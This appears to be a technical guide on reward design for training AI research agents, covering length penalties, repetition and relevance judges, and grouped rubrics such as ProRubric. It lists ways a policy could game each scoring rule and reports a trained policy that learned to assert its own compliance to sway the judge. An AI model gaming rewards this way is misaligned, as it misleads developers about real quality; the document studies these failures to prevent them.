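Many training rewards penalize only reports above a certain length. Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe such a penalty in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, for a research agent they trained much like DR Tulu. The penalty has a soft target of 6,000 characters and a hard cap of 15,000, or about 1,000 and 2,500 words. The developer can choose its maximum size, but it is off by default, so the paper's results probably don't show its effect.

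If the penalty rises in a straight line from the soft target $T$ to the hard cap $C$, it is

$$p(\ell)=\lambda\,\min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\ell-T}{C-T}\right)\right)$$

where λ is the maximum. With λ = 0.2 and the two lengths above, a report of 9,000 characters would lose 0.067 and any report over 15,000 would lose 0.2. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used this form, with a cap of 8,192 tokens and a maximum penalty of 0.5, but most answers probably stayed below its soft target of 4,096.

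With GRPO, a length penalty affects training only if it differs between reports on the same question. Reports below the soft target lose nothing and reports above the hard cap all lose the same amount, so the penalty differs only when some of the eight reports fall between the two lengths or the group includes reports on both sides. If all eight are above the cap, the policy gains nothing by shortening one slightly. Gemini's reports in *ResearchRubrics* average three times the 15,000-character cap, so the penalty would rarely affect a policy that wrote at that length.

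A linear adjustment such as OpenAI's behaves differently. If report $i$ receives $s_i-c(\ell_i-T)$, subtracting the group's average reward leaves

$$(s_i-\bar{s})-c\,(\ell_i-\bar{\ell})$$

The zero point $T$ no longer appears, so moving it from 2,000 to 20,000 characters would not change the update. Training would favor the shorter of two equally scored reports, even if both were already too short. A soft target avoids this by not penalizing reports shorter than the target.

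GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can turn a tiny penalty into a strong one. Suppose four reports have the same rubric score, and their lengths are 9,000, 9,200, 9,200 and 9,400 characters. Their rewards then differ only because of the length penalty. After the division, the shortest report has an adjusted value of +1.4 and the longest has −1.4, however small the penalty. The earlier example gave the same values when the best and worst reports differed by 0.2 in rubric score. A developer could subtract the length penalty after the division, or omit it when the rubric scores in a group are tied, but would need to test either change.

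The more serious problem is that a length penalty may lead a model to cut analysis before it cuts brief mentions of subtopics. In the earlier bus rubric, worth 14 points in total, a 30-word section on a guessed subtopic earned 0.25 points on average, and the 300-word cost comparison earned 0.6. At six characters per word, the guessed section earns about 5.0 points out of 100 per 500 characters, and the comparison earns 1.2. With a deduction at HealthBench's slope of 2.99 points per 500 characters, including the comparison would lower the score, while adding guessed sections would still raise it on average.

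If the judge accepted every cost comparison instead of one in five, the comparison would earn 5.95 points per 500 characters. A deduction between 5.0 and 5.9 points per 500 characters would then remove the guesses and keep the analysis. A length penalty can therefore help only once analysis earns more per character than guessing. A higher weight on the analysis would partly achieve this, as would a policy that succeeds at the analysis more often.

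### Choosing a target when questions differ in breadth

A single length target for all questions is too strict for some and too generous for others. With a soft target of 1,000 words, the policy would lose points for covering every city in the earlier twelve-city comparison, while a target of 4,000 would let it pad a recommendation on one city's buses.

When the person asking states a length, that should be the target. Otherwise, the developer can base the target on the length of the starting policy's reports on the same question. For example, the soft target could be the median length of eight reports, and the hard cap could be twice that. These limits adjust to the breadth of each question without another judge, and they start at a length the policy already writes. However, they also allow for any padding in the starting policy's reports, and they may be too strict if those reports were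 too short. A person should check the targets against a few dozen questions before training.

The target could also depend on how many things the question asks for. Zhu and colleagues build a tree of sub-questions before writing a rubric, and that tree would supply a count. For example, with 1,500 characters for the introduction and recommendation together and 1,500 for each sub-question, the target would be 7,500 characters for a question with four sub-questions and 19,500 for one with twelve. Counting rubric criteria instead would be riskier, because a rubric with many optional subtopics would produce a long target and then reward the policy for filling it.

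This problem is easier for systems that transcribe documents, because each page has a correct transcription with a known length. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) uses two ratios to compare the length of each output with that reference, and includes a 250-character margin in both so that a small absolute difference doesn't count heavily on a short page. A similar margin would help with reports on narrow questions, where one useful paragraph can be a large share of the target length.

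*OCRia-1 Technical Report* also combines two length penalties. It multiplies the content score by a factor below one when an output is much too long or too short, and subtracts further points when an output is too long. It doesn't subtract points for short outputs, because doing so could give an empty page a higher reward than half a page of correct text.

If a developer uses OpenAI's formula as a reward, it can also favor an empty answer over an attempt. An empty answer that meets no criteria and commits no listed fault scores 0 before the adjustment, but on HealthBench Hard it would gain 15.7 points for being 2,000 characters shorter than the length that gets no adjustment. A policy that earns 10 points for a 2,000-character attempt at a hard question would score higher by writing nothing.

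*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) partly limits this. Its researchers estimate their own slope and reference length, keep adjusted scores from falling below zero, and give no credit for brevity to an answer with a safety-critical error. An empty but harmless answer could apparently still gain points. A soft target would be simpler because it gives no credit for brevity.

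### How a policy could exploit each rule

The table lists ways to raise the score without writing a better report. These follow from the formulas, and most are predictions that a developer should check against the policy's reports.

| Rule | What a policy could do |
|---|---|
| Allowance per fact | Add minor facts in a few words each to make room for padding elsewhere |
| Credit for up to K facts | Split one fact into several, add trivial facts until it reaches K, or pad with text that makes no claims |
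| Linear deduction | Drop explanations and citations, or give up on hard questions and write almost nothing |
| Soft target and hard cap | Write up to the target on every question, including those that need less |
| Limit on sentences | Write longer sentences or move text into tables |

In the worked TREC case, suppose the assessors' list included ten more minor facts. If the long answer stated each in 60 characters, it would grow to 4,600 characters, but its allowance would double to 2,000. Its score with β = 3 would rise from 0.656 to 0.738, even though it had no more vital facts and kept all its padding. Giving an allowance only for vital facts would prevent this, but the policy would then lose points for including useful minor details.

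When a coverage reward still gives credit for mentions, the easiest way to save space is to turn the report into a terse list of facts. A report on the bus question might then contain this invented passage:

> Winter range: −30%. Heater: 10 kW. Charging: depot or pantograph. Grid: upgrade likely. Subsidies: available.

The report is short and touches five subtopics, but a transport planner can't tell from it which routes would fail in winter or whether the depot upgrade changes the decision. The length penalty has shortened the report without fixing its superficial breadth, and someone checking average length in the training log would see no problem.

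The safest way to measure length is to count the text of the final report after removing links and the list of sources. If the program counts web addresses, the policy can cut hundreds of characters by citing fewer sources. If it counts the agent's whole response, the policy can cut more by searching less. The program should still count tables, or training will reward the policy for moving its prose into them.

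### Testing whether shorter answers are better

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether a tighter length limit would restore its medical policy's scores on physician criteria, which had fallen during training. The researchers halved the maximum response from 8,192 to 4,096 tokens and kept the same additive reward. In other runs, they kept the 8,192-token limit and added a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. Each result for a trained policy averages three runs.

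| Training | Average characters | Physician criteria | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Coverage reward alone | 11,700 | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Half the token limit | 6,800 | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| KL penalty of 0.005 | 12,700 | 25.8 | 28.8 |
| KL penalty of 0.01 | 12,300 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| KL penalty of 0.04 | 4,100 | 49.3 | 28.4 |

Answers became 42% shorter with the lower limit. The score on physician criteria changed by 1.1 points, which is less than the variation between runs with the same settings, so the policy's medical decisions weren't noticeably better. Coverage, which the rubric rewarded, fell by 1.7 points.

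It is unclear why halving the maximum length shortened the answers this much, since they originally averaged only about 2,900 tokens. The penalty for long answers, which normally started 4,096 tokens below the maximum, may have contributed. If the code kept that margin after the researchers halved the maximum, the penalty would have started at the first token. The test would then have measured the effect of a linear penalty as well as a lower maximum.

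A large cut in length can leave the problem in place. But the shorter answers in this test were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and an urgent referral can be as hard to find in 6,800 characters as in 11,700. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen with answers of 3,000 characters.

Other runs give stronger evidence that length was not the main cause and that the reward changed the content of the answers. When the researchers kept the wording of the criteria but combined the verdicts in two other ways, the policies wrote 10,400 and 10,700 characters on average and scored 34.9 and 36.7 on the physician criteria. Their answers were over 50% longer than those from the run with the lower limit and scored 8 to 10 points higher.

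The two weaker KL penalties removed more than half of the gain in coverage without shortening answers or clearly improving the score on physician criteria. The strongest penalty brought the policy back close to the untrained model on all three measures, and the researchers conclude that it helped only by stopping learning.

That is slightly too strong, because the policy kept 1.8 of the 5.5 points of coverage it would otherwise have gained. With Doubao-lite as the judge, it kept 3.3 of 17.7. But despite this small gain in coverage, it still scored 4.8 points below the untrained model on the physician criteria. A developer who finds that a KL penalty has fixed length inflation should compare the policy's coverage and held-out scores with those of the starting policy to check how much it has still learned.

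## Penalise repetition and irrelevant sections

A length penalty deducts as much for a relevant page, such as one on the bus's cabin heater, as for an irrelevant one on trolleybus history. A developer can instead deduct points for specific faults, such as repetition or sections irrelevant to the question. This requires a judge that can find those faults in a long report, and a deduction larger than any reward they earn.

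### Measuring repetition

A judge that reads a whole report at once often misses repetition when the wording changes between sections, according to *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*. The researchers therefore split each report into paragraphs and have GPT-4o compare them two at a time. GPT-4o scores each pair from 0 to 4, where 4 means almost no repetition, and the report's score is the average. Reworded claims and reused data count as repetition, but extending an earlier paragraph or using the same example to explain something else doesn't.

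A report with $k$ paragraphs has $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. Because this number grows quickly with length, the researchers judge at most 30 pairs per report. They also leave out the first and last paragraphs, because an introduction or conclusion may reasonably repeat the body. In a 40-paragraph report, that leaves 38 paragraphs and 703 pairs, of which they judge about 4%. They don't explain how they choose the 30.

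Three experts scored 120 reports for redundancy, and the judge's scores differed from their average by a mean of 0.31 points. The researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions to match the experts on those same reports, so the difference may be larger on new ones. In a second test, experts ranked three reports for each query. The automated scores gave the same order 61% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, but that ranking combined redundancy with quality.

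The researchers also scored 100 reports from each of four commercial agents.

| Agent | Average tokens | Redundancy score (4 = almost none) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.71 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.50 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.52 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.15 |

The agent with the longest reports repeats itself most, but the scores span only 0.56 points, so an error of 0.31 on a single report is large. Averaging over 100 reports cancels much of the random error, but GRPO compares eight single reports that may be very similar.

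Averaging over pairs also hides repetition concentrated on one point. Suppose 10 of the 38 middle paragraphs make the same point and the others don't overlap at all. Nine paragraphs, or 24%, add nothing. But only 45 of the 703 pairs are repeats, so the report scores 3.74 even if the judge checks every pair and gives each repeat a 0. If the judge checks 30 random pairs, there is a 13% chance that none is a repeat and the report gets a perfect 4.

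A policy could raise this score by adding irrelevant text. Ten more paragraphs on unrelated subjects would bring the total to 1,128 pairs but leave the number of repeats at 45, so the score would rise to 3.84.

Counting repeated paragraphs would be safer for a training reward. The judge would read each paragraph with the text before it and decide whether the paragraph adds anything. This takes 38 calls instead of 703, and the count for the example report would stay at nine however much unrelated text surrounded the repeated paragraphs. A developer would still need to compare the judge's decisions with those of human readers.

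A program can find the most obvious repetition. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) give their judge a Python interpreter to check criteria that code can decide, such as word limits and forbidden terms. Code could also list identical sentences, headings with a single sentence under them and tables with empty cells, so the judge would only have to look for reworded repetition.

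### Measuring relevance

A judge can recognize repetition from the report alone, but it also needs the question to assess relevance. ScholarQA-CS2, an AstaBench set of questions about scientific literature, reports a relevance measure called answer precision separately from its rubric score. DR Tulu (Shao et al.) uses it as one of its four long-form benchmarks.

DR Tulu's total score on ScholarQA-CS2 rose from 72.3 before reinforcement learning to 88.3 after it. The total combines answer precision, which measures relevance, with rubric coverage, citation precision and citation recall. DR Tulu's training rewarded the last three, so the higher total is weak evidence that the reports became more relevant. Developers should log answer precision separately.

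A developer could build a similar measure by having a judge mark each paragraph as relevant or irrelevant to the question. If 8 of the bus report's 40 paragraphs covered trolleybus history and battery chemistry, its precision would be 0.8. Used as a reward, this measure penalises each irrelevant paragraph less in a longer report. One irrelevant paragraph lowers precision by 0.1 in a report of ten paragraphs, but by only 0.025 in a report of forty. A policy could therefore offset the penalty by adding paragraphs that are on topic but unnecessary. Penalising the number of irrelevant paragraphs, rather than their share, avoids this.

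The judge should also ask whether the council could decide equally well without a section, not just whether the section is on topic. Trolleybuses are electric buses, so a judge that checks only the topic could accept their history as relevant. Lv and colleagues gave their human annotators useful wording for this, listing drifting to tangential topics, answering an easier question than the one asked, and ignoring a stated constraint as signs of a worse report.

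### Error criteria written before training

The simplest way to penalise these faults is to list them in the rubric from the start. Lv and colleagues publish an example rubric for a report on common network failures. It has ten positive criteria worth 34 points in total and three error criteria that can deduct up to 5. The error criteria deduct 2 points if the report "merely lists failure names without providing any analysis", 1 point for unrelated content and 2 points for technical errors.

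The judge rates from 1 to 10 how well the report matches each description, regardless of whether the description is of a merit or a fault. Descriptions of faults have negative weights, which turn a match into a deduction, so the judge doesn't have to reverse its ratings for them.

The wording allows common forms of both faults to receive little or no penalty. A report that lists twenty failures and analyzes only one may escape the first deduction entirely because it provides some analysis. A report with one unrelated section in twenty might be rated 3 out of 10 for containing unrelated content. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that rating deducts 0.22 points, while the positive criteria are worth 34. Criteria that apply to each unexplained item or unrelated section would catch more of these faults.

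The same rubric has a positive criterion that awards 5 points for analyzing each failure the report mentions. A bare list misses those 5 points and loses 2 more under the error criterion, so the positive criterion may discourage bare lists more than the error criterion does.

Deductions in these rubrics are typically small. Across 5,651 questions, 21.9% of the criteria describe errors, but the average rubric has 37 positive points and only 5.3 points of possible deductions, and those deductions also have to cover factual errors and omissions.

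Training on these rubrics coincided with more readable reports. On DeepResearchBench, one agent's readability score rose from 44.5 to 50.8 and its overall score from 41.8 to 49.3. With rubrics written by GPT-5, the same agent scored only 46.5 for readability and 43.4 overall. Lv and colleagues didn't train an agent without the error criteria, so it's unclear how much the deductions contributed.

### Negative criteria written during training

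Some faults are hard to predict. Shao and colleagues trained a model without search tools on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Some of its attempts contained Python code, including a script meant to create the survey by comparing entries in a data file. The code didn't lower the score, because the only criterion was that the response mention the first paper on the subject.

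DR Tulu's training is meant to catch such faults as they appear. After the policy has written its eight reports on a question, GPT-4.1 reads the question, the reports with their search results, and the current criteria. It then writes up to five new criteria describing strengths and faults, or none if the current ones are enough. The judge scores all eight reports on the original and added criteria. The training code always keeps the original criteria but prunes the added ones as described earlier, keeping at most the five whose scores vary most.

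The instructions tell GPT-4.1 to be conservative about negative criteria. These criteria should describe active mistakes, not missing features, and GPT-4.1 must not write positive and negative versions of the same criterion. Shao and colleagues hope to catch faults such as copying retrieved text word for word to improve citation scores. GPT-4.1 gives each criterion a title and a description but no weight, so it doesn't set the size of the deduction.

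In the single-question experiment, code became less common when GPT-4.1 could add criteria than when the original criterion was used alone. Training DR Tulu without the added criteria lowered its average over three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. Both comparisons remove the added positive criteria along with the negative ones, so neither isolates the effect of the penalties.

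The rules for keeping criteria also work against some penalties. The scores from a yes-or-no criterion have a standard deviation of 0.5 if four of eight reports have the fault, but 0.33 if only one does. Five positive criteria that split the reports more evenly can therefore displace a penalty for a rare fault. If all eight reports contain padding, a yes-or-no criterion against padding scores them all the same, and the code deletes it. Deleting it doesn't change that update, because equal deductions cancel in GRPO, but this method can't correct a habit shared by every report.

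Liu and Wang raise a related objection, that rubrics based on observed responses can miss requirements that all the responses meet or all violate. Their rubric writer works from the question alone and identifies ways a response could seem relevant but still fail before it writes the criteria. A developer could combine the two approaches by keeping permanent criteria for padding and repetition, which are easy to predict, and adding criteria for unexpected problems such as the Python code.

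### Telling the judge what not to credit

A developer can also leave the rubric alone and instruct the judge to give no credit for length, extra headings or repetitive lists. Lv and colleagues gave models a similar instruction, not to let length influence their evaluation, when asking them to choose between two reports without a rubric. GPT-5 agreed with experts on 59.9% of pairs in this setup, and on 60.3% when it rated each report separately without the instruction. The two setups differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the instruction's effect, but it gives no sign of a large benefit. The pairwise prompt also told the judge to consider the level of detail, which may have favored longer reports.

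The human annotators received much fuller guidance than a single sentence in a judge's prompt can give. Lv and colleagues told them that padding, redundancy and material outside the question's scope should count against a report, and that headings, bold text and bullet points matter only if they make the report more coherent or better suited to the question. Each annotator also practiced on 20 pairs and had to reach 80% agreement with the researchers before starting.

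General instructions to reward depth can fail too. In the 500-step test described earlier, Shao and colleagues also trained the agent on the same criterion for every question, which combined comprehensive coverage, thorough discussion, few factual errors and focus on the topic into a single score. The agent's score on ScholarQA-CS2 rose from 73.4 to 80.6, but its scores fell from 39.4 to 37.5 on DeepResearchBench and from 68.6 to 65.0 on ResearchQA. The criterion required coverage "as comprehensively as possible", so a judge could easily have rewarded breadth even though the next line warned against superficial discussion.

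An instruction not to reward padding has a limited effect even if the judge follows it perfectly, because it withholds credit without deducting points. It can remove any extra points the judge used to give padded reports, but a padded report then scores the same as a concise one, and padding that happens to match a criterion still earns points. It is more useful to tell the judge what doesn't meet a criterion. For example, specifying that a heading or a bare mention doesn't count as discussing a subtopic makes sections added on a guess less likely to earn points.

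The policy may also learn to influence the judge directly. Liu and Wang trained a policy with GRPO, using the most accurate of the pairwise rubric-based reward models they compared. The policy learned to assert its own compliance, and it scored below the original model on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check. A research agent could similarly open a section by claiming that everything in it is relevant to the decision. To test for this, a developer can add such a sentence to finished reports and rescore them, which shouldn't raise their scores.

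### How large the deduction has to be

The earlier bus rubric has 14 points of positive weight, with 3 for the cost comparison and 1 for each of eleven subtopics. Suppose the developer adds a single 2-point deduction for padding. A report that adds five one-sentence mentions, each matching a criterion, gains 5 points and loses 2, so its score still rises by 3/14, or about 0.21. The deduction would have to exceed 5 points for those five mentions to lower the score, and 11 points for all eleven to lower it.

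More generally, suppose the policy adds $n$ sections, each with a probability $q$ of matching a criterion of weight $w$. If the judge notices the padding with probability $d$, a single deduction $D$ makes it unprofitable on average only when

$$D>\frac{n\,q\,w}{d}$$

A judge that detects padding half the time needs twice the deduction of a judge that always detects it. The required deduction also grows with the number of sections.

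The rubric also contradicts itself by rewarding the five mentions as coverage and penalizing them as padding. The developer should remove the criterion for any subtopic the council doesn't need and make the remaining criteria require an explanation. The deduction can then apply only to sections that match no criterion and that the judge considers irrelevant.

It also works better to charge for each irrelevant section. With a deduction of $\delta$ per section, one more guessed section changes the score on average by

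$$q\,w-(1-q)\,d\,\delta$$

points. This is negative when

$$\delta>\frac{q\,w}{(1-q)\,d}$$

The table gives the smallest deduction that removes the gain, for criteria with a weight of 1.

| Share of guessed sections that match a criterion | Judge flags every irrelevant section | Judge flags half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 in 4 | 3 | 6 |

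At the earlier rate of one match in four, twenty guessed sections earn 5 points. If the judge flags all fifteen unmatched sections and deducts 0.5 points for each, the policy loses 2.5 points overall. With the single 2-point deduction, it would gain 3 points.

The share of guesses that match will probably rise during training as the policy learns which subtopics rubrics tend to include. A deduction of 0.5 is enough when one guess in four matches but not when one in two does, so the developer should re-estimate the share at later checkpoints. Telling the judge to reject bare mentions lowers the share, and if it falls from one in four to one in twenty, a much smaller deduction is enough.

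Penalising each irrelevant section also helps when every report in a group is padded. A single fixed deduction would lower all eight reports' scores equally and cancel out when they are compared, but with a per-section penalty, a report with six irrelevant sections still scores higher than one with nine. The policy could respond by merging irrelevant sections into fewer, longer ones, so it may be safer to base the penalty on the number of irrelevant words.

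These conditions concern average rewards, and a deduction just above the threshold may be too weak to affect training noticeably. Developers can avoid calculating the threshold by making some failures impossible to offset, but each mistake by the judge then does more harm.

### When a penalty removes useful material

A larger deduction also does more harm when the judge flags a useful section by mistake. If a section earns $s$ points on average and the judge wrongly flags it with probability $f$, keeping it raises the policy's expected reward only when $s>f\delta$. The bus report's cost comparison earns 0.6 points on average. With a 10% chance of a wrong flag and a deduction of 0.5, the expected deduction is only 0.05 points, so the policy should keep the section.

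A useful section that no criterion mentions has no such protection. Suppose the agent finds that the depot's insurer won't allow buses to charge indoors overnight. The council would want to know this, but the rubric writer didn't expect it, so a section about it earns no reward. Even an occasional wrong flag pushes the policy towards leaving it out. The judge should therefore use the question to decide whether a section is relevant, and not treat the rubric as a complete list of what the reader needs.

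The judge also has to distinguish irrelevant sections from unsuccessful ones. It accepts the policy's cost comparison only one time in five. If it flags the other four attempts as irrelevant, with a penalty of $\delta$ points each, attempting the comparison changes the score by $0.6 - 0.8\delta$ points on average. This average is zero at $\delta = 0.75$, and at $\delta = 1$ the policy scores higher by omitting the comparison. A poor cost comparison should fail its own criterion without also being penalised as irrelevant.

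Penalties for repetition carry a similar risk. A report that opens with its recommendation has to repeat some later findings, and a reader who goes straight to the section on charging may need a reminder of the winter range. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* exempts first and last paragraphs, which protects summaries, but a policy could move its padding there. Limiting the exemption to a summary of about 150 words would leave less room for padding.

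Before training, a person can pick out 100 useful sections from the starting policy's reports, including some that match no criterion, and check how many the judge flags. If it flags five, it probably flags between 2% and 11% of all such sections. During training, the developer can compare new reports with the starting policy's on the same questions and have a person read the missing sections. If those include findings like the insurer's rule, the developer should lower the deduction or correct the judge before continuing.

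## Combine criteria so that depth earns more than mention

A deduction for padding works only while it is larger than the reward the padding earns, which changes during training. A developer can instead combine the verdicts on individual criteria so that a brief mention earns nothing unless the report also contains the related analysis. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes one such method, ProRubric, and compares it with additive scoring in training.

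### Credit for a complete group

Conjunctive grouping gives credit for a group of criteria only when the report meets all of them. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the report complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. For a criterion that describes a fault, complying means avoiding the fault. If $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, the reward is

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k},\qquad W_k=\sum_{i\in I_k}|w_i|$$

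The product is 1 only if every criterion in the group holds, and a complete group earns the total weight of its criteria.

Additive scoring pays a fixed amount for each criterion, but here the value of a criterion depends on the rest of its group. If the policy complies with criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the criteria are independent, then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\in I_k,\;j\neq i}p_j$$

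Suppose a group earns its weight only when all four of its criteria are met, and the policy meets three of them 90% of the time and the fourth 20% of the time. If the criteria are independent, raising the hard criterion's probability by 0.1 adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.073 of the group's weight, while the same improvement in an easy one adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.016. With additive scoring and equal weights, both would add 0.025. Real criteria aren't independent, since a report with a sound cost comparison probably mentions energy prices too, but improving the hard criterion should still add more.

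This incentive nearly disappears when a group contains several hard criteria. If the policy meets one criterion 90% of the time and the other three 20% of the time, it meets all four in 0.7% of reports. On about 94% of questions, none of the eight reports would meet all four, so the group would have no effect on the update.

Every group also needs at least one demanding criterion. The earlier bus rubric gives 3 points to the cost comparison and 1 point to each of eleven subtopics. Suppose the developer groups the comparison with three subtopics that affect cost, and splits the other eight into two groups, one on daily operation and one on effects on residents. A report that mentions all eleven subtopics but has no cost comparison completes two groups and scores 8/14, or 0.57. A report with the comparison and its three related subtopics scores 6/14, or 0.43.

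The developer could reverse that order by dropping the group on residents, if the council doesn't need it, and adding to the group on operation a 3-point criterion that requires the report to work out which routes a bus can finish in winter. The report that only mentions subtopics would then score 0, and the one with the cost comparison would score 6/13, or 0.46.

### How ProRubric forms its groups

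Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads each question and sorts its criteria into two to five groups. For medical questions, the groups follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency or planning tests. The model then rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. Its instructions forbid lists of terms to mention and require a description that a judge can apply only by reading the whole answer.

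Each group's description ends with a failure clause, which states a condition under which the group earns nothing, whatever else the answer contains. During training, the judge returns one yes-or-no verdict per group. An automatic check confirms that every criterion belongs to exactly one group, but it doesn't verify that the new description is correct.

More material can offset a deduction, but it can't restore credit to a group whose failure clause applies. The policy can still make up the points in other groups, because the reward adds the group scores together. In the earlier example of a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric combines 32 criteria into four groups.

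| Group | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a possible emergency | 59 | 25% |
| Explaining possible causes | 118 | 51% |
| Describing the expected tests | 36 | 15% |
| Communicating clearly | 20 | 9% |

An answer that doesn't send this patient to urgent care could still earn 75% of the points. The explanation of causes has twice the weight of the emergency only because the original rubric gave more weight to criteria about causes. A developer who uses this method should check that the group weights match what the reader most needs.

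The failure clauses in this example also do little to limit padding. Seven of their ten conditions describe missing content, such as a scan of both painful regions. The other three describe treating the situation as non-urgent, stating a definite diagnosis and using unexplained jargon. None of the ten concerns irrelevant material, and one requires a closing summary that repeats the safety message. A clause for a research report could instead withhold credit if most of a section has no bearing on the council's choice.

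### Training with the same criteria combined differently

The researchers trained the same Qwen3-4B model with several rewards and scored each version on the held-out physician criteria used earlier. Each trained model's score is the average of three runs.

| Reward | Physician criteria | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
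| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, whole checklist judged at once | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that additive training had lost, and coverage didn't fall. Even the worst grouped run (31.9) outscored the best additive run (28.4), so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference. A model twice the size showed the same pattern, with scores of 29.5 for additive scoring, 40.9 for grouping, 45.8 for ProRubric and 47.6 for judging the whole checklist at once.

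All-or-nothing credit doesn't seem essential. When the judge read the whole checklist and gave one score from 1 to 10, the policy did as well as with ProRubric. It also did about as well when each ProRubric group could earn partial credit. The researchers conclude that both alternatives help because neither scores each criterion alone and adds up the results. Judging the whole checklist is easier to try because it needs no grouping, but the developer loses the separate verdicts that help trace undeserved points.

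The effect of the failure clauses is uncertain. Removing them lowered the score by 2.3 points, but ProRubric's three runs ranged from 34.5 to 39.8. The test also removed only sentences with explicit failure wording, so some failure conditions probably remained.

With a single group, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets, so those sets gave GRPO no training signal. Coverage ended lower than with several groups.

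DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and judged the results, which could have favored ProRubric. One run with groups written by Doubao-lite scored 38.1, compared with 39.8 for the matching run. With GPT-5.6-luna as the judge, the additive policy scored 14.4, ProRubric 20.3, the whole-checklist policy 21.6 and the policy with unrewritten groups 22.4. All the alternatives beat additive scoring with both judges, but the two judges ranked those alternatives differently, so these results don't show that ProRubric's rewriting is better than simple grouping in medicine.

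The untrained model still scored higher than all of them on the physician criteria. In comparisons without a rubric, it beat ProRubric in 33% of decided pairs when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge and in 80% when GPT-5.6-luna was the judge.

### Repeating the edit test

The researchers also repeated their edit test with each reward. The figures are changes in points out of 100. A paraphrase raised every reward by about 1 point.

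| Edit to the answer | Additive | Same criteria, grouped | Whole checklist | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +3.3 |
| Add a high-risk test that the patient does not need | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |

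Grouping removes the reward for an unexplained name. The remaining gain under ProRubric is 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. The researchers credit the failure clauses with making the needless test lower the score, but the test lowers it nearly as much when the judge reads the whole checklist, which has no failure clauses. A judge who forms an overall view may penalize the test even though no criterion mentions it.

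Deleting the key recommendation still lowers the score only slightly. Conjunctive scoring may partly cause this, because if an answer already fails a group of criteria, the deletion can't lower its score for that group any further. A developer who repeats this test on research reports should choose reports that meet every criterion in the group before the deletion.

ProRubric also gives large rewards for added text that is correct and relevant. In the test that compared placements, adding such text at the end of an answer raised the medical reward by 48.8 points under ProRubric and 41.4 under additive scoring. In science, the reward rose by 28.9 and 19.5 points, respectively. These comparisons use only 35 medical and 108 science answers, but the result makes sense because extra material can supply the last missing part of a group and earn the group's full weight.

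This helps explain why ProRubric's answers average 9,800 characters, over three times their length before training. These answers seem more useful than those from additive scoring. For the message "My baby has a fever", the ProRubric policy wrote 5,277 characters and met both physician criteria, while the additive policy wrote twice as much and met neither. But the ProRubric policy can still raise its score by writing more.

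Combining ProRubric with a KL penalty for drifting from the original model limited length much better.

| Reward and KL penalty | Physician criteria | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| ProRubric, 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| Additive, 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, 0.04 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

With the stronger penalty, ProRubric almost matched the untrained model on the physician criteria and had slightly better coverage. With the weaker penalty, it kept nearly half of its coverage gain and lost 6 points on the physician criteria. A developer who cares about both measures may prefer either version to ProRubric alone.

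### Science and literature questions

The researchers also compared the methods in other domains, using the four general criteria described earlier. The table shows each method's gain over additive scoring in one run.

| | Medicine | Dialogue | Science | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same criteria, grouped | +11.0 | +7.6 | +2.6 | +1.5 |
| ProRubric | +20.4 | +6.6 | +10.0 | +5.8 |

Simple grouping recovered all of the loss from additive training in dialogue, but little of the 11-point loss in science. There, judging the whole checklist at once gained between 0.5 and 3.2 points across three runs, and rewriting the criteria one by one but still adding them up gained about 2. ProRubric, which both groups and rewrites the criteria, gained an average of 7.5 points over three runs, with at least 5 in each.

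The researchers suggest that long lists of demanding criteria overburden the judge. That explanation seems doubtful, because the medical rubrics are about four times as long and whole-checklist judging worked well on them. It's unclear which part of ProRubric made the difference in science.

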